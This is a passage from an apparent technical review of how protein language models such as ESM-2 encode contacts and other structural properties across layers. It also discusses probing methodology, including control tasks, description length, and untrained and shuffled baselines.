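Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much memory would be needed. With 20,000 families, an average length of 256 residues and 400 couplings per pair, storing every pair would take

$$20{,}000 \times \binom{256}{2} \times 400 \approx 261 \text{ billion numbers}$$

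If each residue had only four contacts worth storing, the total would be about 4 billion, close to the parameter count at which ESM-2 models begin to improve more slowly. Sharing motifs between families would reduce the total further. This estimate makes motif memory plausible but is weak evidence for it, because a network doesn't need one parameter for each coupling.

The evidence that ESM-2 doesn't predict contacts from physics is strongest against the idea that it uses physics alone. The model could combine remembered motifs with general rules, such as which amino acids suit a buried strand, and its accuracy would still depend on how many of a protein's relatives were in the training data.

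### Proteins without close relatives

In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) tested how well contact prediction works on proteins the model is less likely to have memorized. The test used structures released after ESM-2's training data and excluded any protein with at least 50% sequence identity to an entry in UniRef50 over most of its length. Of 553 proteins, 56 passed this filter, and 29 of them formed the final test set.

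For ESM-2 650M, the precision of the categorical Jacobian at $L/2$ was 0.733 on 200 of the proteins from the earlier benchmark and 0.369 on the filtered set. The precision of a plain average of ten attention heads, chosen using ten other proteins, dropped by about 30 points to 0.459. Thorstenson treats these drops as an upper limit on the effect of memorization, because the filtered proteins may also be harder. The definition of contact also differed slightly between the two sets.

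The remaining precision is far better than chance, so ESM-2 doesn't need a close relative to predict contacts. But the filter allows distant relatives, which could share motifs with the training data. The result is therefore consistent with either memorized motifs or more general rules.

The comparison also shows that one run of the model can replace the thousand or more runs that the Jacobian needs. Most of the useful attention heads in ESM-2 650M were in layers 28 to 32, so contacts are easiest to read near the end of the network. Thorstenson found almost no usable contact signal in two large ProGen2 models. Their one-sided context alone doesn't explain this, since residue 53 can still attend to residue 6. The ProGen2 models also differ from the others in architecture and training data.

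### Renaming the amino acids

In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested whether ESM-2 behaves like a Potts model, as one might expect if it predicts contacts using coevolution. They consistently renamed the amino acids, for example writing every lysine as tryptophan and every tryptophan as glycine. The same alignment columns still vary together after the renaming. A Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment has the same coupling tables with rows and columns reordered, so its contact map doesn't change.

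Renaming the amino acids did change ESM-2's contact map. Across nine proteins, the 650M model kept an average of only 1.5% of its top predicted contacts when all 20 amino acids had new names, but 65.5% when the renaming only exchanged similar amino acids, such as lysine and arginine. The number of changes doesn't explain the difference, because in cytochrome c, replacing 76 of 104 residues with similar ones preserved 70% of the predicted contacts, while random replacements at the same positions preserved about 1%. In GB1, however, even exchanges of similar amino acids preserved only 7% of the predicted contacts.

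Batra and Keluskar conclude that accurate contact maps don't prove that a language model computes contacts through coevolution. This is right if "coevolution" means calculating couplings from an alignment, as a Potts model does. But they refitted the Potts model to sequences with renamed amino acids, while ESM-2 kept the weights it had learned from the original alphabet. ESM-2's failure on the renamed sequences would be expected if it finds stored couplings by recognizing motifs, because renaming makes the motifs unrecognizable. It would also be expected if ESM-2 used folding physics, because a chain with different amino acids would fold differently or not at all.

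Accurate contact maps on natural proteins also do not show which mechanism the model uses. A Potts model, a memory of families, a memory of motifs and a set of physical rules could all rank the pair of residues 6 and 53 in GB1 near the top, because the two residues do touch. To distinguish these mechanisms, researchers need either inputs for which the mechanisms predict different contacts or evidence about the model's internal steps. Nainani and colleagues looked for evidence about the internal steps in a circuit study of contact prediction.

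## Do simple properties appear in early layers and complex ones in late layers?

Simple properties do appear earlier to some extent. Properties that depend on a single amino acid are readable from the start, secondary structure becomes readable in early layers, and contacts and binding sites in later ones. But the layers that predict each property best don't follow this order, and researchers disagree about what determines them. One explanation is that a protein language model builds complex properties from simpler ones, layer by layer. Another is that a property is easiest to read near the last layer if it resembles the training task, and earlier if it doesn't.

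### An order by complexity

Researchers first described this order, from simple to complex, in other networks. In image classifiers, early layers detect lines and curves, while deeper ones detect faces and objects. In BERT, Tenney and colleagues found that the steps of linguistic analysis followed a fixed order.

Vig and colleagues extended the idea to proteins. For each property, they measured the share of attention $a_l$ that it received in layer $l$ of TapeBert, averaged over heads. They then ordered the properties by the center of gravity of that attention:

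$$\bar l = \frac{\sum_l l\, a_l}{\sum_l a_l}$$

Attention to binding sites and contacts was more concentrated in deep layers than attention to secondary structure, which matches the order found by probing the hidden states.

In most of the models that Vig and colleagues studied, though, some heads in most layers, not just the deep ones, directed much of their attention to binding sites. It is also unclear what these heads respond to. One head in layer 11 of TapeBert directed nearly half of its strong attention to binding sites, which make up 4.8% of residues. It directed 64% to residues that cells chemically modify after making the protein, which make up only 0.8%. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some residues must have both labels. The head may respond to something the two groups share, such as evolutionary conservation, which is arguably a simpler property than either.

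The study described in the Mila abstract tests this more broadly, covering 22 concepts from annotations of human proteins in eight models from the ESM-2 and AMPLIFY families. Early layers captured basic physicochemical properties and short motifs best, the next layers captured secondary structure best, and the middle layers captured domains best. So even here, the most complex concepts weren't captured best at the end of the network.

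The first step in this order follows from how the models encode their input. Let $e_a$ be the vector for amino acid $a$ before the first layer, and let $y_a$ be any property that depends only on the amino acid, such as how strongly it avoids water. A linear probe predicts the property perfectly if it satisfies

$$w \cdot e_a + b = y_a \quad \text{for all 20 amino acids}$$

This is always possible if the 20 vectors are linearly independent, and even the smallest ESM-2 has 320 numbers per vector. Averaged over a protein, the same probe gives

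$$w \cdot \bar h + b = \sum_{a=1}^{20} f_a\, y_a$$

where $f_a$ is the share of amino acid $a$ in the protein. This is exactly the protein's average value of the property. No later layer can improve on a perfect score, and a network with random weights would do equally well at this point. Finding such properties in the early layers is therefore no evidence that the model builds anything up in stages.

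The order in which properties appear is informative only for those that depend on context. These range from short motifs of a handful of residues to helices of perhaps a dozen and domains of often a hundred or more. The number of residues doesn't determine how many layers a model needs, because attention can reach the whole chain in the first layer. One head could average the amino acid composition of a long stretch, as the section on disorder showed. A better measure of complexity would count steps that depend on earlier steps. For example, a model might have to identify helices before it could identify a domain made of them. Probe scores alone can't show whether one step depends on another.

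### Data, compute and parameters

The Mila study also reports that how well probes could read biological concepts depended more on training data and compute than on the number of parameters. These factors are hard to separate using ESM-2 alone, because all its sizes trained on about a trillion amino acids, so the larger models also used more compute.

A comparison with ESM C gives some support to the finding. Joeres and colleagues list 6.2 trillion amino acids for ESM C 300M. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so the ratio to ESM-2 650M is

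$$\frac{300 \times 6.2}{650 \times 1} \approx 2.9$$

ESM C 300M had less than half the parameters but nearly three times the compute. With nearest-neighbor probes at each model's best layer, it scored higher on 7 of 15 tasks and lower on 8. Extra data and compute appear to have compensated for much of the size difference, although the two models also differ in architecture and the kind of sequences they were trained on.

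### Similarity to the training task

Joeres and colleagues found no fixed progression from simple to complex properties. They tested 13 models on 12 whole-protein tasks, and 10 of them on three residue-level tasks. The whole-protein tasks covered fluorescence, binding strength, stability, melting temperature, species, solubility, membrane association, location in the cell, fold and superfamily. The residue-level tasks were three-class secondary structure, eight-class secondary structure and binding sites for small molecules.

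Scores for the residue-level tasks generally rose throughout the network. Scores for most whole-protein tasks rose steeply over the first few layers, peaked somewhere between 10% and 90% of the way through, and then fell. Joeres and colleagues attribute this difference to the training task, which also concerns single residues.

Work on text models suggests why other information might become harder to read in the last layers. Joeres and colleagues cite Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), who described two stages in masked text models. The model first gathers context, while the identity of the input token becomes less prominent, and then reconstructs the token. If a protein model had the same two stages, many whole-protein properties would be easiest to read from the layers before reconstruction begins.

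Two experiments support the idea that the training task shapes the curves. In one, Joeres and colleagues used 10,000 protein domains to fit the probes described earlier, which predict masked and next amino acids. The probes' loss fell at almost every layer in both ESM-2 and ProGen2.

The other is the further training of ESM-2 150M on whole-protein tasks, which made the scores for each new task rise fairly steadily from layer to layer, up to the last. But this doesn't explain why whole-protein properties differ so much in the original model, since none of them was part of its training. Joeres and colleagues likewise note that these tasks seem equally far from the training task yet have different curves.

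Zeisler and colleagues found signs that further training mostly strengthens the layers' existing organization. If so, the original model's curves depend on more than the final objective.

### How often is the last layer best?

The last layer gave the best linear probe in about 18% of combinations of model and task in one version of the paper by Joeres and colleagues, and in about 21% in a later version. If every layer were equally likely to be best, the last layer would be best in only about 5% of these combinations. It is therefore best about four times as often as expected by chance, although another layer is usually better.

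The share also differs less between the two kinds of task than the explanation might suggest. With nearest-neighbor probes, the last layer matched the best score in 6 of 30 residue-level cases (20%) and 24 of 156 whole-protein cases (15%). This difference could easily be due to chance, because there are so few residue-level cases and two of the three tasks behind them use the same residues. The scores come from the same validation proteins used to choose the best layer, so small differences between the best layer and the last may be noise.

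How much the score drops is more informative. The table gives nearest-neighbor scores from Joeres and colleagues for two models, measured as correlations for fluorescence, binding strength, stability and melting temperature, and as MCC for the rest.

| Task | Level | ESM-2 650M, best layer | ESM-2 650M, last layer | ESM C 300M, best layer | ESM C 300M, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | protein | 0.834 | 0.560 | 0.817 | 0.344 |
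| Small-molecule binding sites | residue | 0.515 | 0.412 | 0.466 | 0.267 |
| Fluorescence | protein | 0.722 | 0.626 | 0.735 | 0.648 |
| Location in the cell | protein | 0.580 | 0.529 | 0.576 | 0.499 |
| Stability, mostly designed proteins | protein | 0.747 | 0.684 | 0.749 | 0.729 |
| Binding strength of GB1 mutants | protein | 0.879 | 0.813 | 0.867 | 0.822 |
| Secondary structure, three classes | residue | 0.753 | 0.736 | 0.745 | 0.689 |
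| Stability, mutants of natural proteins | protein | 0.911 | 0.906 | 0.923 | 0.919 |
| Solubility | protein | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.338 |
| Melting temperature | protein | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.704 | 0.692 |
| Species | protein | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

The drop is hard to predict from whether a task concerns residues or whole proteins. Fold, a whole-protein task, loses the most, but binding sites, a residue-level task, come second. Several other whole-protein tasks lose little or nothing. For melting temperature, for example, the last layer gave the best nearest-neighbor score in all five ESM-2 models.

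Part of the drop depends on the probe. For fold, the last layer of ESM-2 650M scores 0.560 with nearest neighbors but 0.778 with a linear probe, so fold, like secondary structure, must still be fairly easy to read there. In ESM C 300M, both probes do badly at the last layer, where the linear probe scores only 0.217.

A linear probe can also fail on a layer that contains the relevant information. When linear probes used the last layer to predict the stability of mostly designed proteins, the correlation between predicted and actual stability was −0.168 for ESM-2 650M and −0.547 for ESM C 300M. Nearest-neighbor predictions from the same hidden states reached 0.684 and 0.729. A strongly negative correlation on held-out proteins is more likely due to a bad fit than to the layer having lost the information.

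### The same property in different datasets

The strongest evidence against a simple ordering by complexity is that prediction scores for the same property can change across layers in different ways depending on the dataset. Resistance to unfolding and melting temperature both measure a protein's stability. Shallow layers best predicted resistance to unfolding in a dataset of mostly designed proteins, but for melting temperature across natural proteins, nearest-neighbor scores fell sharply after the first tenth of the network and recovered toward the end.

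Joeres and colleagues suggest that the probe for melting temperature partly identifies the species. The natural proteins come from 13 species, some adapted to heat, and species differ in their amino acid composition. Composition is easiest to read in the first layers and becomes easier to read again in the last layers, where the model predicts amino acids. A high score for melting temperature could therefore reflect composition more than a particular protein's fold.

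Joeres and colleagues found that shallow layers gave the best scores for deep mutational scans, which measure the effects of many mutations in one protein. For diverse natural proteins, the best layers were deeper. The GB1 scan used here covers 149,361 variants with changes at four positions, and the fluorescence dataset covers 54,024 variants of a jellyfish protein.

A plausible reason is that a scan holds most complex properties constant. Nearly all GB1 variants belong to the same family, so information about the family can't help a probe rank them. The probe mainly needs information about which amino acid is at each of the four positions. The average of the vectors before the first layer gives only the amino acid composition, so swapping the residues at two of the positions wouldn't change the average. A few layers could combine each amino acid with its position, giving the swapped variants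 different averages.

A useful baseline would give each amino acid a separate weight at each of the four positions:

$$\hat y = b + \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m(x_m)$$

The baseline has 80 weights and a constant. If the probe on the best early layer barely beat this baseline, it would be using little more than which mutations are present. A larger advantage could show that the language model represents interactions between mutations.

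These results seem to conflict with the common practice of scoring mutations with the model's output probabilities, which come from the last layer. Joeres and colleagues point out that output probabilities and supervised probes use different information. The output probabilities apply the training task directly, while a supervised probe learns the effects of mutations from measured variants and may need only local sequence context. The best layer for studying mutations therefore depends on the prediction method.

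Different labels on the same proteins give similar curves across the layers, which also suggests that the dataset matters. The average correlation between curves was 0.978 for membrane association and location in the cell, 0.847 for melting temperature and species, and 0.681 for fluorescence as a number and as an active-or-inactive label. If more detailed labels needed deeper layers, the curves might have differed more. But this is a weak test, because the labels in each pair are closely related and most curves rise steeply at first, which raises any correlation.

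Distance from the language model's training data doesn't explain the pattern well either. Joeres and colleagues tested two sets of designed enzymes, each with about 70% sequence identity to its closest natural relatives. Probes predicted the activity of designed chorismate mutases about as well as that of natural ones. They predicted the activity of designed lysozymes poorly at every layer, but that set had only 190 sequences, so the probe may have had too few examples. In the stability data, similarity to the probe's training sequences mattered more than similarity to the language model's.

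### The shape of each layer

Researchers could choose the best layer without any labels if they could identify it from the geometry of the hidden states. Joeres and colleagues tested whether this works, using methods from *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023), which compared ESM-2 with an image model.

One measure is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. ESM-2 650M represents each protein with 1,280 numbers, but the proteins might lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. To estimate how many, one finds each protein's nearest and second-nearest neighbors, at distances $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$. If the intrinsic dimension is $d$, the ratio $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$ follows

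$$P(\mu_i > x) = x^{-d} \quad (x \ge 1), \qquad \text{so one estimate is} \qquad \hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

A point's second-nearest neighbor is typically 41% farther away than its nearest neighbor in two dimensions, but only 7% farther in ten. Joeres and colleagues found intrinsic dimensions below 10 for most datasets and layers.

Another measure is neighborhood overlap, the share of a protein's ten nearest neighbors that stay the same from one layer to the next. It was high except in the first and last layers, so the middle layers change the arrangement of proteins only gradually. According to Joeres and colleagues, Valeriani and colleagues had already found that the first and last layers resemble each other in such measures. They attributed this to masked training, because the first layers encode amino acids and the last ones predict them.

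Joeres and colleagues confirmed these general patterns but could not use them to predict the best layer. Geometry doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't pick different layers for tasks that label the same proteins differently. It could still have identified one good layer for each dataset, because the curves for such tasks were often similar, but it didn't. The intrinsic dimension describes how many directions the proteins vary in, not whether any of those directions predicts stability or location in the cell.

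### Can both explanations be right?

The two explanations conflict less if one separates onset from peak. Take an invented eight-layer model with these scores:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure, each residue | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Domain, whole protein | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

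The probe score for secondary structure first reaches 95% of its best value at layer 3, and the score for the domain does so at layer 5, which fits an order by complexity. The scores peak in the opposite order, at layer 5 for the domain and layer 7 for secondary structure, which fits an order by similarity to the training task. Vig and colleagues and Joeres and colleagues could therefore both be describing curves like these.

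The Mila result is harder to reconcile with the late peaks that Joeres and colleagues found in models from the same ESM-2 family. The findings conflict if the Mila result means that secondary structure peaks before the middle layers, but not if it means that secondary structure becomes readable there and remains so. Publishing the score at every layer for each concept would show which reading is correct.

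A second complication is that the whole-protein tasks also use averaged hidden states and have far fewer examples than the residue-level tasks. The SCOPe40 dataset has 15,176 proteins with an average length of 185, so a probe for secondary structure has about 2.8 million labeled residues, while a probe for fold has only 15,176 labels, one per protein. A probe with few examples is more likely to overfit, and this could affect some layers more than others.

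Averaging hidden states can change which layer a property seems easiest to read from, even though it is a reasonable way to compress them. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* reports that other compression methods gave worse predictions on average.

A better comparison would probe the same two properties at both the residue level and the whole-protein level. For secondary structure, one probe would predict whether each residue is in a helix, and another the share of helix in the whole protein. For domains, one probe would predict which domain each residue belongs to, and another which domains the protein contains. If complexity determines the order, the helix probe should peak in an earlier layer than the domain probe at both levels. If the level of the label matters more, both residue-level probes should peak in later layers than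 both whole-protein probes. Each residue-level probe should also be fitted to one random residue per protein, to rule out the number of examples as the cause.

Both explanations also need a measure that doesn't depend on the curves. Joeres and colleagues suggest that a task's performance across layers can serve as a proxy for its similarity to the training task. That may be useful in practice, but a similarity inferred from a curve can't then explain the curve. For residue-level labels, one could start with the mutual information between the label $Y$ and the amino acid $X$:

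$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the amino acid the model has to predict. It ignores the rest of the sequence, so it would be only a first approximation. If it predicted which residue-level properties peak latest across many more than three tasks, the explanation based on the training task would be much stronger.

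### Choosing a layer

Since neither complexity nor geometry reliably identifies the best layer, it is safest to test the layers on the task at hand. PLMSommelier, the software described earlier, does this with a 15% sample of the data. It repeats the selection with five random seeds and warns the user if the results differ greatly. In the datasets that Joeres and colleagues tried, its confidence was always moderate or high, and the shortened models often scored slightly better. Keeping 20 of the 33 layers of ESM-2 650M, for instance, would cut computation by about 40%.

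The 15% figure may not apply to small studies. It comes from datasets of about 12,000 to 149,000 proteins, where 15% is at least 1,800 labeled examples. For a laboratory with 200 measured variants, 15% is only 30. That laboratory would do better to use all its training data with cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used in turn as the validation set. Joeres and colleagues also found that larger models worked better with small samples.

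Researchers can also combine layers. A 2025 study by Kumar and Jha, cited by Joeres and colleagues, found that averaging the middle to final layers predicted the function of kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules) better than using the last layer alone. Hart and colleagues adapted early exit, a technique from text models that lets a network make its prediction from an intermediate layer. The choice of layer matters less if researchers have enough data and computing power to train the language model further, because that training makes the relevant information easier to extract from the last layer.

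## When does a high probe score mislead about what the model has learned?

A probe can score high for reasons other than what the language model learned in training. The sequence alone may predict the label, the regression may have learned the task without much help from the hidden states, or the test proteins may be related to the training proteins. Incomplete labels, by contrast, make the score too low.

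### No layer adds information

By the data processing inequality described earlier, no layer can hold more information about a label $Y$ than the protein's sequence $S$ does. With $H^{(l)}$ as all the hidden states at layer $l$,

$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;H^{(1)}) \ge I(Y;H^{(2)}) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;H^{(L)})$$

A higher probe score at a deeper layer is therefore a sign of easier access, not of new information.

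Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the inequality is an equality for the text model BERT. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same vectors, which is very likely when the vectors are made of continuous numbers. With unlimited computing power, one could recover the sentence from its vectors, so the network has lost no information about it.

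The same argument applies to a single hidden state if attention has brought information from every residue into it. GB1's sequence takes about $56 \times \log_2 20 = 242$ bits to write down, and a hidden state of 1,280 16-bit numbers can hold 20,480 bits. An unlimited probe could recover the whole sequence from $h_{30}$, predict the fold by its own methods, and then correctly classify residue 30 as part of a helix. We would learn nothing about ESM-2 from the probe's excellent score, because the probe would have predicted the structure itself.

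Pimentel and colleagues conclude from this that anyone who wants to estimate information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weaker probe gives a looser lower bound. But a perfect probe would measure only how well a sentence determines its grammar, which is a fact about language, not BERT. They suggest that researchers instead study how easily a probe can extract a property, but they leave open how to define "easily".

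### Measuring ease of access

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one definition. Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory it holds as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code gets nothing from it. They therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to use:

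$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the true label given $X$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only logistic regressions, the result is how much the best linear probe reduces the prediction loss. For example, predicting helix, strand or coil from their frequencies alone (40%, 25% and 35%) gives an average loss of 1.56 bits per residue. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.60 bits, the layer holds 0.96 bits of linearly usable information per residue.

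Usable information can increase from layer to layer, just as decrypting a message makes it more useful. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully says that computation makes existing information more usable without adding new information, so the inequality still holds for Shannon information.

Linear predictors are a sensible choice of $\mathcal{V}$ for a transformer because, apart from a rescaling step, an attention head computes its queries, keys and values as linear functions of the hidden state. The heads of layer 21 can therefore access in a single step anything a linear probe can decode at layer 20, though they may not use it.

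Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease differently, by including the effort of learning. Imagine a sender who has the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits the first small batch of labels without any compression. Both then fit the same probe to that batch, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all $n$ labels. With $K$ classes and batches ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length in bits is

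$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after batch $i$. A property that the probe can learn from a few examples gets a short code, because almost every batch compresses well. Two layers can have the same final accuracy and very different code lengths if one of them needs far more examples to reach it.

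### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and applied it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might count as a preposition throughout. Since no language model can have learned these labels, a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They define

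$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

A linear probe on the first of two contextual layers in ELMo, an older text model, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 percentage points. A neural network probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more complex probe was much better at memorizing random labels but only 0.1 percentage points better at the real task.

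Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer and helps the probe there, so the first layer may not represent parts of speech any better.

Description length separates real labels from random ones without any tuning of the probe. The table gives Voita and Titov's results for a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 consists of the word vectors before any context is added.

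| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but encoding the random labels took 75% more bits. The code for real labels is shortest at layer 1, the first contextual layer, while selectivity is highest at the second. A paper that reports only one of these measures can make either layer look better, depending on which it reports.

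Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks altogether. The ideal solution to one is a lookup table that returns the label each word had in training, so maximizing selectivity means choosing a probe that is bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize that, since knowing a language involves a good deal of memorization. Their alternative is to compare the representation $R$ with a simplified version of it, $c(R)$, from which the context has been removed:

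$$\text{gain} = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R))$$

BERT's gains were small. For parts of speech, word vectors without context gave an estimate at least as good as BERT's in six of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's advantage was at most about 12% of the label's total uncertainty. Words are mostly unambiguous, so a high probing score for parts of speech is weak evidence of how a model uses context. Amino acids are much more ambiguous, since an alanine can be in a helix, a strand or a coil. Context can therefore help a secondary structure probe more, and the window baseline described earlier is one suitable $c(R)$.

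### Control tasks with only 20 amino acids

The size of the vocabulary prevents Hewitt and Liang's control from transferring directly to proteins. The following argument for this is reasoning rather than a published result.

Suppose the control gives each type of amino acid a random label, so that every lysine is "helix", every glycine is "strand", and so on. A linear probe then needs only the residue's identity to get every label right. It can read identity perfectly before the first layer, and identity usually remains easy to read in later layers. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.996 for decoding identity after 48 layers of the structure predictor Boltz-1.

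The control accuracy would therefore be close to 100%. With an accuracy of about 86% on real secondary structure, ESM-2 650M would have a selectivity of about −14 points, but only because amino acid identity is easier to read than secondary structure. The control would also lower selectivity most in the layers where identity is easiest to read, which probably include the last layers of a masked model.

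Measuring description length doesn't solve the problem, because the random labels would have a shorter code than the real ones. After a few hundred residues, the probe would have trained on every amino acid several times, and the remaining random labels would take almost no bits to transmit.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem in text models. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help with a random task, because a representation that encodes word identity already contains most of what the task requires.

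A control over longer segments would be harder to solve. One could choose a random label for each possible sequence of three residues and assign it to the middle residue. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar control for text, with labels for single tokens, pairs or triples, depending on the property. The table shows what to expect with 2.8 million training residues, about the size of the SCOPe40 data, if all segments were equally common. The ceiling is the accuracy of a lookup table that stores the label of every segment seen in training and returns the most common class, which makes up 40% of labels, for any other segment.

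| Segment length | Possible segments | Training examples per segment | Test residues with a known segment | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 140,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 350 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 0.9 | 58% | 75% |
| 7 | 1.28 billion | 0.002 | 0.2% | 40% |

Segments of three residues look the most useful for the control. Each of the 8,000 possible segments occurs often enough for a probe to learn its label, but a linear probe on 1,280 features can't memorize that many arbitrary labels. As a rule of thumb, a linear classifier can fit random two-way labels for about twice as many points as it has features, or about 2,560 here. The control score would show how well a given probe can look up short segments from a given layer. At seven residues the control is useless, because even a probe that had memorized every training label would do no better than guessing.

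Another option is to shuffle the real labels among residues of the same amino acid, so that each alanine receives the label of some other alanine. The shuffled labels keep the link between alanine and helix but lose any link to context, so the difference between the probe's scores on the real and shuffled labels measures what it detects beyond amino acid identity.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to a text model's reasoning steps, where a probe could exploit a state's position in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. At the layers in the main analysis, all 50 probes beat the within-position shuffle, with an average AUC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. In general, a control should be built around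 the shortcut available to the probe, such as the amino acid for a residue, or the composition or family for a whole protein.

### Untrained networks

Rives and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones to isolate the effect of training, but an untrained network can also score high. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe then identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Random weights still mix each word's vector with those of its neighbors, and a probe can learn to use the mixture. The two differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer.

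How much an untrained network explains depends on the property. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random ones:

| Property | Word vectors only | Random first layer | Trained first layer | Share of the improvement without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 68% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% | 16% |

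An untrained baseline for one property therefore can't be used for another. In the same study, the layers of the random network all had nearly the same description length, while those of the trained network differed, so a probe curve that changes with depth is some evidence of training, even where the untrained score is high.

In a protein model with random weights, attention probably spreads fairly evenly over the chain. Consistent with this, Vig and colleagues found no attention weights above 0.3 in a random network. With attention this even, each residue would receive roughly the average of all the others, which reflects the protein's composition. Composition is very informative about disorder, so a probe on an untrained transformer should predict disorder well.

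*ProtModernBERT* (2026) compares several protein language models with randomly initialized versions on secondary structure. The random versions of ESM-2, AMPLIFY and ProtModernBERT had non-trivial accuracy across four test sets, while the random version of ProtBERT had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) near chance. The paper suggests that ProtBERT's way of marking positions and its older normalization make sequence properties harder to learn from scratch.

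ProtBERT's collapse shows that an untrained network can also be too weak a baseline. Amino acid identity alone predicts secondary structure better than chance, so a probe trained on the amino acid sequence alone would have beaten the untrained network. A fair test needs both baselines, and the untrained network's random weights must stay frozen while the probe is trained, as in any probing study.

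### Shuffled sequences

Shuffling a protein's residues keeps its amino acid composition but destroys almost everything else. If a model's hidden states are as informative about the shuffled sequence as about the real one, the information must come from composition.

A study from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, *Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models*, applies this test to protein families. It covers six families from the Pfam database and four models: ESM-2, ProtBERT, ProtXLNet and ProteinBERT. For each layer it gives the average cosine similarity between members of the same family, $\text{In}$, and between members of different families, $\text{Out}$. It then compares

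$$\frac{\text{In}}{\text{Out}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta = \text{In} - \text{Out}$$

for real and shuffled sequences. The curves for shuffled sequences closely followed those for real ones on both measures, and often matched or exceeded them. In ProtXLNet the ratio rose with depth, which might look like a model building up a concept of protein family, but shuffled sequences typically did as well or better. ProtBERT had a spike in the middle layers, and so did its shuffled sequences. In ESM-2 and ProteinBERT, family separation was weak overall.

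This is good evidence that similarity between hidden states can reflect composition even when it appears to reflect family, but it is much weaker evidence about linear probes. Cosine similarity uses all dimensions, so a few with very large values, like the outlier in ESM-2 3B, can make all proteins look alike, whereas a linear probe can ignore them. Joeres and colleagues found that linear probes on ESM-2 650M predicted a protein's superfamily with an MCC of 0.835 at the best layer, which would be unlikely if the hidden states held little information about family. Six families are also a small sample, and families with distinctive compositions would be easy to separate by composition alone.

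A direct test would be to fit the superfamily probe on real sequences and apply it to shuffled copies of the test proteins. If the MCC stayed near 0.8, the probe would be using amino acid composition. If it fell sharply, the probe would depend on residue order, although part of the drop could occur because shuffled sequences are unlike anything in the model's training data.

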